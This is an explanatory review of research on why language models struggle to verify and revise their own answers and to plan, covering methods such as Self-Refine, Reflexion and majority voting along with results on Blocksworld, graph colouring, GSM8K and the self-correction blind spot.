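# Why language models struggle to check their own work and carry out long plans, and whether outside orchestration helps

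## What do self-critique and planning require of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and developers now also use the models for work that takes many steps, such as writing and testing software. Such work calls for self-critique, in which a model evaluates its own answer, identifies what is wrong with it and revises it. It also calls for planning, which means working out which steps to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. Both abilities depend on how a model produces text.

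### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, called the context, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The program running the model draws one token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again. *From Conventional LLMs to Reasoning Models to Agents* (Raschka, 2026) goes through the same loop with "The capital of Germany is". Out of ten thousand draws, most but not all would give "Berlin".

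Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. In the textbook's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability that the model picks "all" from 44% to 59%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises that probability to about 95%.

The model also bases its predictions on its own earlier output, exactly as it does on the user's words. If it has written that 7 × 8 is 54, it predicts everything afterwards from text that includes that mistake. It cannot delete the number. It can only write a correction later, and the correction has to be a likely continuation of text that contains the mistake. During pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, the model does not practice correcting its own mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin explain that it always sees the true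 preceding words from the corpus at this stage, never its own guesses.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write one by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in the prompt gave only answers. When the examples included steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

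Writing out intermediate steps seems to help a language model because it then predicts the answer from a context that already holds the partial results. The extra computation that comes with longer output doesn't explain the gain. Wei and colleagues had two Google models of the time, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, write a row of dots in place of the steps, and the models did about as well as they did with no steps at all. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either. A wrong partial result also stays in the context, where it can lead to a wrong answer. Among 50 wrong LaMDA solutions that the researchers read, 46% were nearly correct, with only a small slip such as an arithmetic error or one missing step.

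Chat models up to 2024 mostly went through three stages of training: pretraining, then imitation of good responses to instructions, then adjustment towards the responses that people preferred. A reasoning model also gets a large amount of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and it learns to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this training as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to many questions and shifting the model towards the correct ones. If the problem is to sum the primes below 20, for example, the model can reason in any way. A short program then extracts the final number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise.

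OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first prominent model of this type. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek then published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero was rewarded only for a correct final answer and a correct format, not for the reasoning in between. During training, its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer and began to include checks, reconsidered steps and changes of approach that nobody had demonstrated to it. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often.

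In a reasoning model, some self-critique happens in the chain of thought, before the user sees an answer and without anyone asking for it. GPT-4 and the other models of 2023 were not trained as reasoning models, so results about their self-critique may not hold for their successors.

### The three jobs inside self-critique

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) splits self-critique into verification, critique generation and critique consideration. Suppose a model has answered 29 to the apple problem by adding the 6 new apples to the original 23. Verification means judging whether the answer is right, so the model has to conclude that 29 is wrong. Critique generation means saying what is wrong with it, which is that 20 apples went into lunch and the answer never subtracted them. Critique consideration means using that criticism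 to write a new solution that subtracts the 20 apples and makes no new mistake.

A model can do any one of these jobs and fail at the others. It may detect that 29 is too high but attribute the error to the wrong step, or explain the error correctly and then repeat it. A low score for the whole loop is therefore little help in identifying which job failed, so researchers have to test each job separately.

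A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, whether it is a model or an ordinary program. It can make two kinds of error: a false acceptance, which is accepting a wrong answer, and a false rejection, which is rejecting a right one. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives. If a verifier judges ten answers, six right and four wrong, and accepts five of the right ones and one of the wrong ones, its false acceptance rate is one in four, or 25%, and its false rejection rate is one in six, about 17%.

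A false acceptance ends the process with a wrong answer, while a false rejection sends a correct answer back for revision, where the model may spoil it. A single accuracy figure can hide either error. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 proposed solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle, in which no two connected points may share a colour. It gave the correct verdict 72.4% of the time, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every solution. Only 118 of the solutions were correct, and GPT-4 rejected 113 of them.

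A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. For graph colouring, a sound verifier needs only a few lines of code, which check each connection and reject the solution if any connection joins two points of the same colour.

### What counts as a plan

Planning research defines a planning problem as an initial state, a set of available actions, and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can occur, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) illustrate this with a delivery problem, in which the plan is to load a package, drive the truck to London, and unload the package.

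The best-known test problems come from Blocksworld, a table with some blocks on it and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block has nothing on top. It can put a held block on the table or on another block that has nothing on top. Picking up a block leaves the hand full and frees whatever was underneath.

Take three blocks. At the start C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan is valid:

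| Action | Why the rules allow it | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lift C off A | Nothing is on C; the hand is empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| Put C on the table | The hand holds C | A, B and C on the table |
| Pick up B | Nothing is on B; the hand is empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| Put B on C | The hand holds B; nothing is on C | B on C; A on the table |
| Pick up A | Nothing is on A; the hand is empty | Hand holds A; B on C |
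| Put A on B | The hand holds A; nothing is on B | A on B, B on C: the goal |

A shorter proposal is to pick up B, put B on C, pick up A, and put A on B. The first two actions are legal and achieve half of the goal. But C is still sitting on A, so A is now at the bottom of a tower with C and then B above it, and the third action breaks a precondition. The plan is invalid, though nothing in its wording shows this. Noticing the fault requires tracking the state after every action, which programs called plan validators do mechanically. Researchers commonly use one named VAL, which is a sound verifier for plans.

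Planning is also distinct from execution, which means carrying out the steps. A model might have the correct six-action plan above in its context and still write, at the fourth action, that it puts B on A. That is an execution failure. A model could also carry out the four-action proposal faithfully until the rules stop it, which is a planning failure. Many tests score only the final outcome, so they don't distinguish between these failures, which need different fixes.

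### Why checking looked like the easy part

Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and ten blocks in about 59 million. Finding a plan means searching among these arrangements, while checking a proposed plan takes one pass through its actions. The complexity class NP includes many problems, such as graph colouring, that appear very hard to solve even though anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. By analogy, a model that could not reliably solve a problem might still recognise a wrong solution. People, too, often spot mistakes in a draft that they could not avoid while writing it.

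Stechly and colleagues doubted that the analogy holds. Complexity theory counts the steps an algorithm needs. They argued that if a model answers by recalling something close to its training data, the complexity of the task should matter little, and checking need not be any easier than solving. Still, the optimistic view was widespread in 2023, and two methods from that March became its standard examples.

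In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used a single model with three prompts, which ask for an answer, feedback on that answer, and a version improved using the feedback. The feedback and revision steps repeat for up to four rounds, with every earlier version and comment kept in the context. Examples in the prompt show the model that feedback should name a specific fault and propose a concrete action. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced by the formula n(n+1)/2, and the revision uses the formula. *Self-Refine* reports an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, most of them about writing or code quality, but almost no gain in mathematics.

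*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model attempts the same task repeatedly. An evaluator scores each attempt by this model, called the actor. If the attempt fails, a model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which the actor reads before starting again from the beginning. The method keeps at most three reflections in memory. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

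Whether a model is critiquing its work unaided depends on where the evaluator's verdict comes from. In Reflexion's programming tasks, the model wrote its own unit tests and an interpreter ran them. In a text-based household game, one version of the evaluator was a fixed rule that triggered a reflection when the actor kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the model's answer with the correct one. Researchers reserve the term intrinsic self-correction for self-critique without tools, tests, correct answers, other models or any other outside information. The basic form of Self-Refine fits this definition, while most versions of Reflexion had outside help with judging.

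One of the household games shows that a model can do one of these jobs better than another. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt the actor found a mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, and picked the mug up. It then went to desk 2, wrote that it had found a lamp there although the game listed none, and tried twice to switch it on without success. According to the reflection, the actor should have looked for the lamp first and the mug afterwards, and the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt the actor went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. Shinn and colleagues attribute the first failure to inefficient planning, but it looks more like an error in execution, since the actor took the mug before trying the lamp on both attempts. The diagnosis was therefore doubtful, and the second attempt probably succeeded because the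 reflection had noted where the lamp stood.

### Majority voting and orchestration

A simpler way to improve a model's accuracy, without any self-critique, is to sample many answers and keep the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, now often called majority voting. With 40 chains of thought per question, it raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The winning answer doesn't actually need a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can work even for a model that is right only 30% of the time, provided its wrong answers are spread across many different answers. For example, the correct answer wins if it appears in three of ten samples and no other answer appears more than twice. But if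 the model's most common answer is wrong, more samples make that answer more likely to win. The method also requires answers that a program can match and count, so it works better for numerical answers than for essays.

The program that draws the 40 samples and counts the votes is an example of orchestration, which is a program that surrounds one or more models, splits up the work, passes information along, calls checkers and decides what happens next. Developers also call it scaffolding or a harness. The loops of Self-Refine and Reflexion are small examples. A larger one is the system that OpenAI entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. A version of o1 with extra programming training wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and the surrounding system chose which 50 to submit using the contest's public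 tests, tests the model had written, and a learned scoring function. The system scored 213 points, and OpenAI estimated that random picks from the same candidates would have averaged 156.

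## Does a model's answer improve when it criticises itself?

Most models from 2023 usually became less accurate when they revised their own reasoning without outside help. Models from 2025 and 2026 often improve their answers by reviewing them, especially on problems whose conditions they can check one by one. But few of the studies that report such gains compare them with the gains from using the same amount of computation in other ways.

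### Correct answers as a stopping rule

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-examined methods that had reported large improvements. They used a loop like Self-Refine's, in which the model answers, reviews its answer and answers again. Some earlier experiments, including Reflexion's on questions about Wikipedia articles, had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop once they matched. The model therefore never revised a right answer, so further rounds could raise its score but not lower it.

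With this stopping rule, Huang and colleagues also found large gains. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. But random guessing could produce most of the second gain. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and the loop allowed two revisions, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random option it had not yet tried would fix half of the errors and raise GPT-3.5's score to about 88%.

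The researchers then withheld the correct answers, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table includes HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
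| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

No model ended with a higher score than it started with. Some of the losses are small enough to be chance. GPT-4-Turbo answered only 200 questions per test, so its drop from 91.5% to 90.0% on GSM8K amounts to three questions. The drops for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA and Llama 2 on both tests are far too large to be chance. The wording of the request also mattered. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a percentage point on GSM8K when asked to "verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation". With another wording, its CommonSenseQA score fell from 84% to 74.5% after one round.

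Self-critique sometimes worked. One problem asks how much Christina will spend on gift bags at $2 each. She has invited 16 guests and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice and gives $18. On review, it noticed the mistake and answered $24. But when GPT-3.5 changed a GSM8K answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct.

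### Weak first prompts

Self-Refine's earlier results, reprinted in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), varied widely by task. GPT-4's score for reversing the sentiment of a text rose from 3.8 to 36.2, while its mathematics score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. Where the gains were large, self-criticism may simply have made up for poor instructions on the first attempt.

Huang and colleagues tested this on one of Self-Refine's tasks, writing a coherent text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt didn't clearly require the text to include all of them, while the feedback prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones. With those prompts, self-critique raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt requesting a paragraph with all the concepts, coverage on the first attempt was 81.8%, and self-critique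 lowered it to 75.1%.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found both problems in other studies. Some of Self-Refine's initial prompts contained examples with wrong target labels. In studies of removing toxic language, the initial prompts often included no instruction to respond harmlessly. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that a model can improve its own answers on general tasks through prompting alone.

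A fair test depends on the claim. To show that a model can improve its own best answer unaided, researchers need a strong first prompt and no outside information at any stage. If the claim is about self-critique with outside information, the first attempt should have that information too, where possible. Letting a system search the web only during revision is therefore unfair, because it could have searched before answering. Running a program the model has written is fair, because there is nothing to run until the first attempt is finished. To show that self-critique beats other methods, researchers have to compare it with strong methods that use a similar amount of computation.

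Kamoi and colleagues apply their standards to negative results as well. They argue that a study reporting failure should have used good critique prompts, and point out that most work on intrinsic self-correction, including that of Huang and colleagues, used simple ones. They also accept that self-correction can work on some tasks. For example, a model asked to name some politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than producing the list.

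### GPT-4 on puzzles and plans

GSM8K and CommonSenseQA are imperfect tests because GPT-4 already scored high on GSM8K, published questions may have been in its training data, and CommonSenseQA's multiple-choice format makes answers easy to revise. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati of Arizona State University therefore used Blocksworld problems, which programs can generate afresh and check exactly. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems with a single answer, 55 when it criticised its own plans, and 88 when the plan validator VAL checked the plans and reported the errors.

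Stechly and colleagues extended the experiment to 100 problems in each of four tasks. The tasks were Blocksworld, graph colouring, Game of 24 (combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24) and Mystery Blocksworld (the same rules as Blocksworld under misleading names). The loop stopped when GPT-4 accepted its own solution. Otherwise, the next prompt included the criticism and all previous attempts, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as the checker with a sound verifier and varied how much feedback it gave.

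| Task | Single answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier, verdict only | Sound verifier, first error named | Sound verifier, 15 fresh attempts | Sound verifier, 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

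GPT-4's false rejections explain the fall from 16% to 2% in graph colouring. It rejected 95.8% of correct colourings in the earlier test of its judgement, so the loop usually discarded a right answer and continued until it timed out on a wrong one. Its false rejection rate was 97.1% in Mystery Blocksworld but only 15.5% in ordinary Blocksworld, the one task where self-critique helped. Valmeekam and colleagues caution that even this gain may come partly from having several attempts.

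In Blocksworld, the remaining damage came from the checker accepting wrong plans. GPT-4 accepted 18.6% of the wrong plans in Stechly and colleagues' test, but in Valmeekam and colleagues' experiment it had accepted 38 of the 45 plans (84%) that were wrong when the loop ended. Repetition probably explains much of the difference. A loop that keeps producing wrong plans gives the checker up to 15 chances to accept one. If each check independently had an 18.6% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one acceptance in 15 checks would be about 95%.

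GPT-4's criticisms were often wrong as well. In graph colouring, it cited connections that did not exist. In Game of 24, Stechly and colleagues showed it expressions that all equalled 24. It calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct, so it sometimes rejected an expression after calculating the right value.

A sound verifier removed both kinds of error, and accuracy rose in every task. For the two right-hand columns of the table, the researchers also dropped the feedback and gave GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly, with no record of earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted a solution or the attempts ran out. This did about as well as detailed feedback in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, and with 25 attempts it did slightly better in Game of 24. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from making many guesses and having a reliable verifier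 check them. That is too strong for Blocksworld, where GPT-4 could use correct criticism. Its accuracy was 87% when the verifier named the first error, compared with 72% from 25 fresh attempts.

### Fixes minus breakages

Self-critique can change accuracy in only two ways: by fixing a wrong answer or by breaking a right one. The net change is the number of fixes minus the number of breakages, divided by the number of questions. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, rewrites this in terms of rates. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *h* the share of right answers that it breaks. Then:

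change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama 3.1 70B first gave 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones. After self-criticism and revision, it had corrected 122 of the wrong answers (35%) but replaced 159 of the right ones with wrong ones (5.4%). Although it was more than six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to replace a right one, its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had started with over eight times as many right answers as wrong ones.

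The formula also shows that fixes and breakages cancel out when *a* = *r* / (*r* + *h*), which is about 87% for these rates. Revision would raise accuracy below that point and lower it above, and Llama started at 89%. A model that gets better at answering therefore also has to get better at leaving right answers alone, or revision will start to lower its accuracy.

Zhang measured this balance for 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Zhang also tried five wordings of the request to reconsider on 11 models, using BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and more forceful wording added more breakages than fixes.

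A large gain from self-criticism can reflect a low starting score. In Zhang's data, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, correcting 381 wrong answers and making 44 right ones wrong. But Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured about 82% for the same model on a sample of GSM8K without self-critique. Something in Zhang's setup, perhaps the first prompt or a limit on answer length, seems to have lowered the first score, and revision recovered only part of the loss.

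### Newer models and easier checks

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent evidence in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They tested five newer models, partly on tasks where checking should be easy. One was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the solver has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. For the clauses "A or B" and "not A or C", setting A and C to true works. Checking an assignment only requires going through the clauses. The other task in the table is the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The table gives fixes and breakages as percentages of all problems.

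| Model | Task | First answer | Fixes | Breakages | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | SAT | 34.6% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | SAT | 78.6% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | SAT | 60.7% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | BBEH | 27.75% | 8.5% | 9.75% | 26.5% |
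| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH | 35.0% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | BBEH | 39.0% | 7.0% | 3.25% | 42.75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | BBEH | 42.0% | 15.5% | 9.75% | 47.75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows most clearly how the effect of self-criticism varies by task. On 234 SAT problems, it corrected 42 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones. On 400 BBEH problems, it corrected 51 wrong answers but spoiled 53 of the 140 it had right at the start (38%), a net loss of two. On the open-ended part of BBEH, all five models gained between 1.4 and 11.7 points.

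In both SAT and graph colouring, a solution is correct if it meets a list of simple conditions. GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring in the earlier experiments, whereas these models almost never spoiled a correct SAT assignment. The puzzles and prompts differ, but newer models have probably become much better at this sort of checking. To see whether ease of checking also mattered within BBEH, Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate how easy it was to verify answers in each of its 23 sub-tasks. The rating had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from self-critique. Movie recommendation was rated low for both ease of checking and the amount of reasoning involved, and self-critique lowered the score on it by 4.3 points.

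When a task has no clear right answer, a model may revise its answer without good reason. In the word game Codenames, where one player gives a clue to a set of words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues when reviewing them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved.

It is harder to tell how much of the SAT gain comes from self-critique. The first prompt told the model to analyse the formula and give an assignment, while the review prompt told it to check the clauses one at a time before answering. On the open-ended BBEH problems, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine". Stav and colleagues kept new facts about the task out of the review prompts, but these prompts asked for more written working, which Wei and colleagues had already shown raises accuracy by itself. Asking for a clause-by-clause check in the first SAT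 prompt would have separated the effect of self-critique from the effect of written working.

Tie and colleagues' benchmark, CorrectBench, is broader but less controlled, covering 11 correction methods and about 100 questions from each of seven sets. Averaged over the models, Self-Refine added 5.3 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on the harder problems of MATH, and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Reflexion without its outside tools lowered scores on GSM8K by 18.8 points. The GPQA result is doubtful because the average score before correction was only 18.6%, while guessing would give 25% on GPQA's original four-option questions. If the benchmark kept those options, something was wrong with the first answers, and much of the gain may come from fixing that.

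Tie and colleagues also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed and broke answers with Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes and answers questions that test its first response. On HotpotQA it fixed 52.1% of its wrong answers and broke 6.7% of its right ones. Because Claude's accuracy on HotpotQA was already 88.3%, the formula gives a gain of about 0.2 points, although Tie and colleagues took such figures as a sign of effective correction. The result for AQUA, a set of algebra questions, is almost the same. The reasoning models in the benchmark tended to gain little, which Tie and colleagues attribute to the checking these models already do before answering.

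### What the same effort would buy elsewhere

Stav and colleagues did not test majority voting, and CorrectBench compares self-critique only with single answers. An answer, a critique and a revision take three calls to the model, which could instead produce three independent answers, with the most common one chosen. In CorrectBench, Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy on MATH from 68.5% to 75.0%, but it used 2,019 tokens per problem, compared with 791 for a plain answer. Two or three plain answers would have used about as many tokens and might have improved accuracy as much.

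*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared majority voting with other methods, including ones in which a model inspects its own output. It tested three small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 GSM8K questions and 150 competition problems. Each method was compared with voting that used the same number of tokens, counting those spent on critiques. No method reliably beat voting. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own output, accuracy was lower than with voting, but only ten of these differences were statistically reliable, and only two remained so after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

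To isolate the model's judgement, Mirzaei drew eight answers and either let the model pick the best or took the most common one (voting). Voting scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two tests with the smallest model, but only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher with the largest, differences that could be due to chance. The gap between voting and rewriting did not close in the same way. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting. The original Reflexion never retried with the smallest model, which approved all of its own answers.

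Results from small models and mathematics are a narrow basis for a general rule, but a larger reasoning model shows the same pattern. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, grew less accurate with each round of revision, while majority voting steadily improved its results. It was among the models most affected by earlier errors in the context, so others may do better. Training can also change the outcome. In *PAG* (2025), a small model trained to correct itself did better with eight answers, each revised once, than with 64 independent answers.

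But majority voting isn't a strong alternative to self-critique on every task. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 GPT-4 answers, accuracy was 6% in Game of 24, 14% in graph colouring and 42% in Blocksworld, almost the same as with a single answer. Voting works only when correct answers match, and these puzzles have many different solutions. SAT problems can also have many solutions, so a fairer comparison there would be to generate new attempts and check them with a few lines of code. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 75.6% of the SAT problems at the first attempt, so two independent attempts would solve about 94%, the same as it reached with self-critique. That estimate is optimistic, because the model is likely to fail again on a formula it has already failed to solve. For Mistral Large, even the optimistic estimate is only 57%, below the 65% it reached with self-critique.

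## Why do models miss their own mistakes?

Models miss their own mistakes for several reasons, and researchers can't yet say how much each one contributes. A model may never run the check that would expose an error. It may leave an error in its own output that it would correct in a user's message, or rate its own work too generously. But models also overlook errors in others' work, so favouring their own can't be the whole explanation.

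### Checks that a model never carries out

Checking a solution often takes far fewer steps than finding one, but this helps a model only if it carries out those steps. A program that checks a graph colouring goes through every connection in turn, but a model can write "correct" as its next word, after no more computation than it uses for any other word.

Kambhampati and his colleagues at Arizona State argued that checking a solution may be no easier than producing one for a model that mostly recalls its training data. Consistent with this view, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct graph colouring.

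Kambhampati's objection fits the newer models that Stav and colleagues tested less well, because those models gained more from self-critique on tasks that were easier to check. But the review prompt for the SAT problems in effect had the models write out the checking algorithm. The objection is therefore strongest when a model gives its verdict without working through the check.

A model that works through a check can still get it wrong, though. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words alphabetically, doing arithmetic and tracking objects as they change places. Models had to identify the first mistaken step or report that there was none. In one solution, for example, the fourth step leaves "hypochlorite" out of the alphabetical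 order, although the final answer has it in the right place. Human annotators with no special expertise labelled four of the five kinds of puzzle and agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, was right only 52.9% of the time.

GPT-4 got that score by giving a yes-or-no verdict on each step. It scored 39.8% when it had to name the mistaken step straight away, and 43.4% when it reasoned about each step before giving a verdict. The reasoning raised its score from 65.3% to 90.7% on tracking objects but lowered it from 67.7% to 10.3% on logical deduction. Another measure in the paper implies that GPT-4 reported no mistake in most of the logical deduction solutions, although 294 of the 300 contained one.

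More checking also brings more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues found that models wrongly flagged more error-free solutions when they wrote more for each check. For example, if a model wrongly objected to 5% of correct steps, it would reject 46% of correct twelve-step solutions.

### The same error in two places

A model may also know enough to correct an error and still not do so. Tsui (2025) tested for this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. A chat model's context is a single text, with markers showing which parts come from the user and which from the model. In the first condition, Tsui wrote the beginning of the model's reply, including the error, and let the model continue. In the second, the model wrote a fresh reply to the message containing the error.

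One question asks for 1 + 1, and the error is the sentence "The answer is 3." The model corrected it to 2 when the sentence was in the user's message, but ended its reply right after it when the sentence was in the model's own turn.

Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

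Accuracy is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, scored 19.0% on GSM8K problems with the error in its own turn and 89.5% with the error in the user's, which gives a blind spot of 79%. A blind spot of 0% means the model does equally well in both cases, and a negative value means it does better with errors in its own turn.

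The benchmark has three sets of problems. The first contains 286 trivial questions such as 1 + 1. The second contains 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The third contains 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems, with mistakes that language models made on their own. Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that were not reasoning models or had their reasoning mode switched off. Their blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy.

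| Position of the error | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's turn, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. On the trivial questions, with the error in its own turn, Llama 4 Scout reached the right answer 97.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Qwen3 14B without reasoning. Tsui also tested two closed models, one of which, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), had an average blind spot of 41.4%.

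Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Tsui got the idea from reasoning models, several of which most often continued with "Wait" when they found an error in their own turn. After "Wait", a correction becomes a likely continuation of the text.

Tsui suspected that ordinary training data made corrections unlikely, and counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in collections of example responses that developers use for training. In five ordinary collections, the median response contained none of them. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics, so the model probably learned to reconsider its answers rather than to do better mathematics.

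The 76.0% figure somewhat overstates the benefit. On two of the three sets, the trained model also became worse at correcting errors in the user's turn, which by itself makes the blind spot smaller. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's turn, but rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own.

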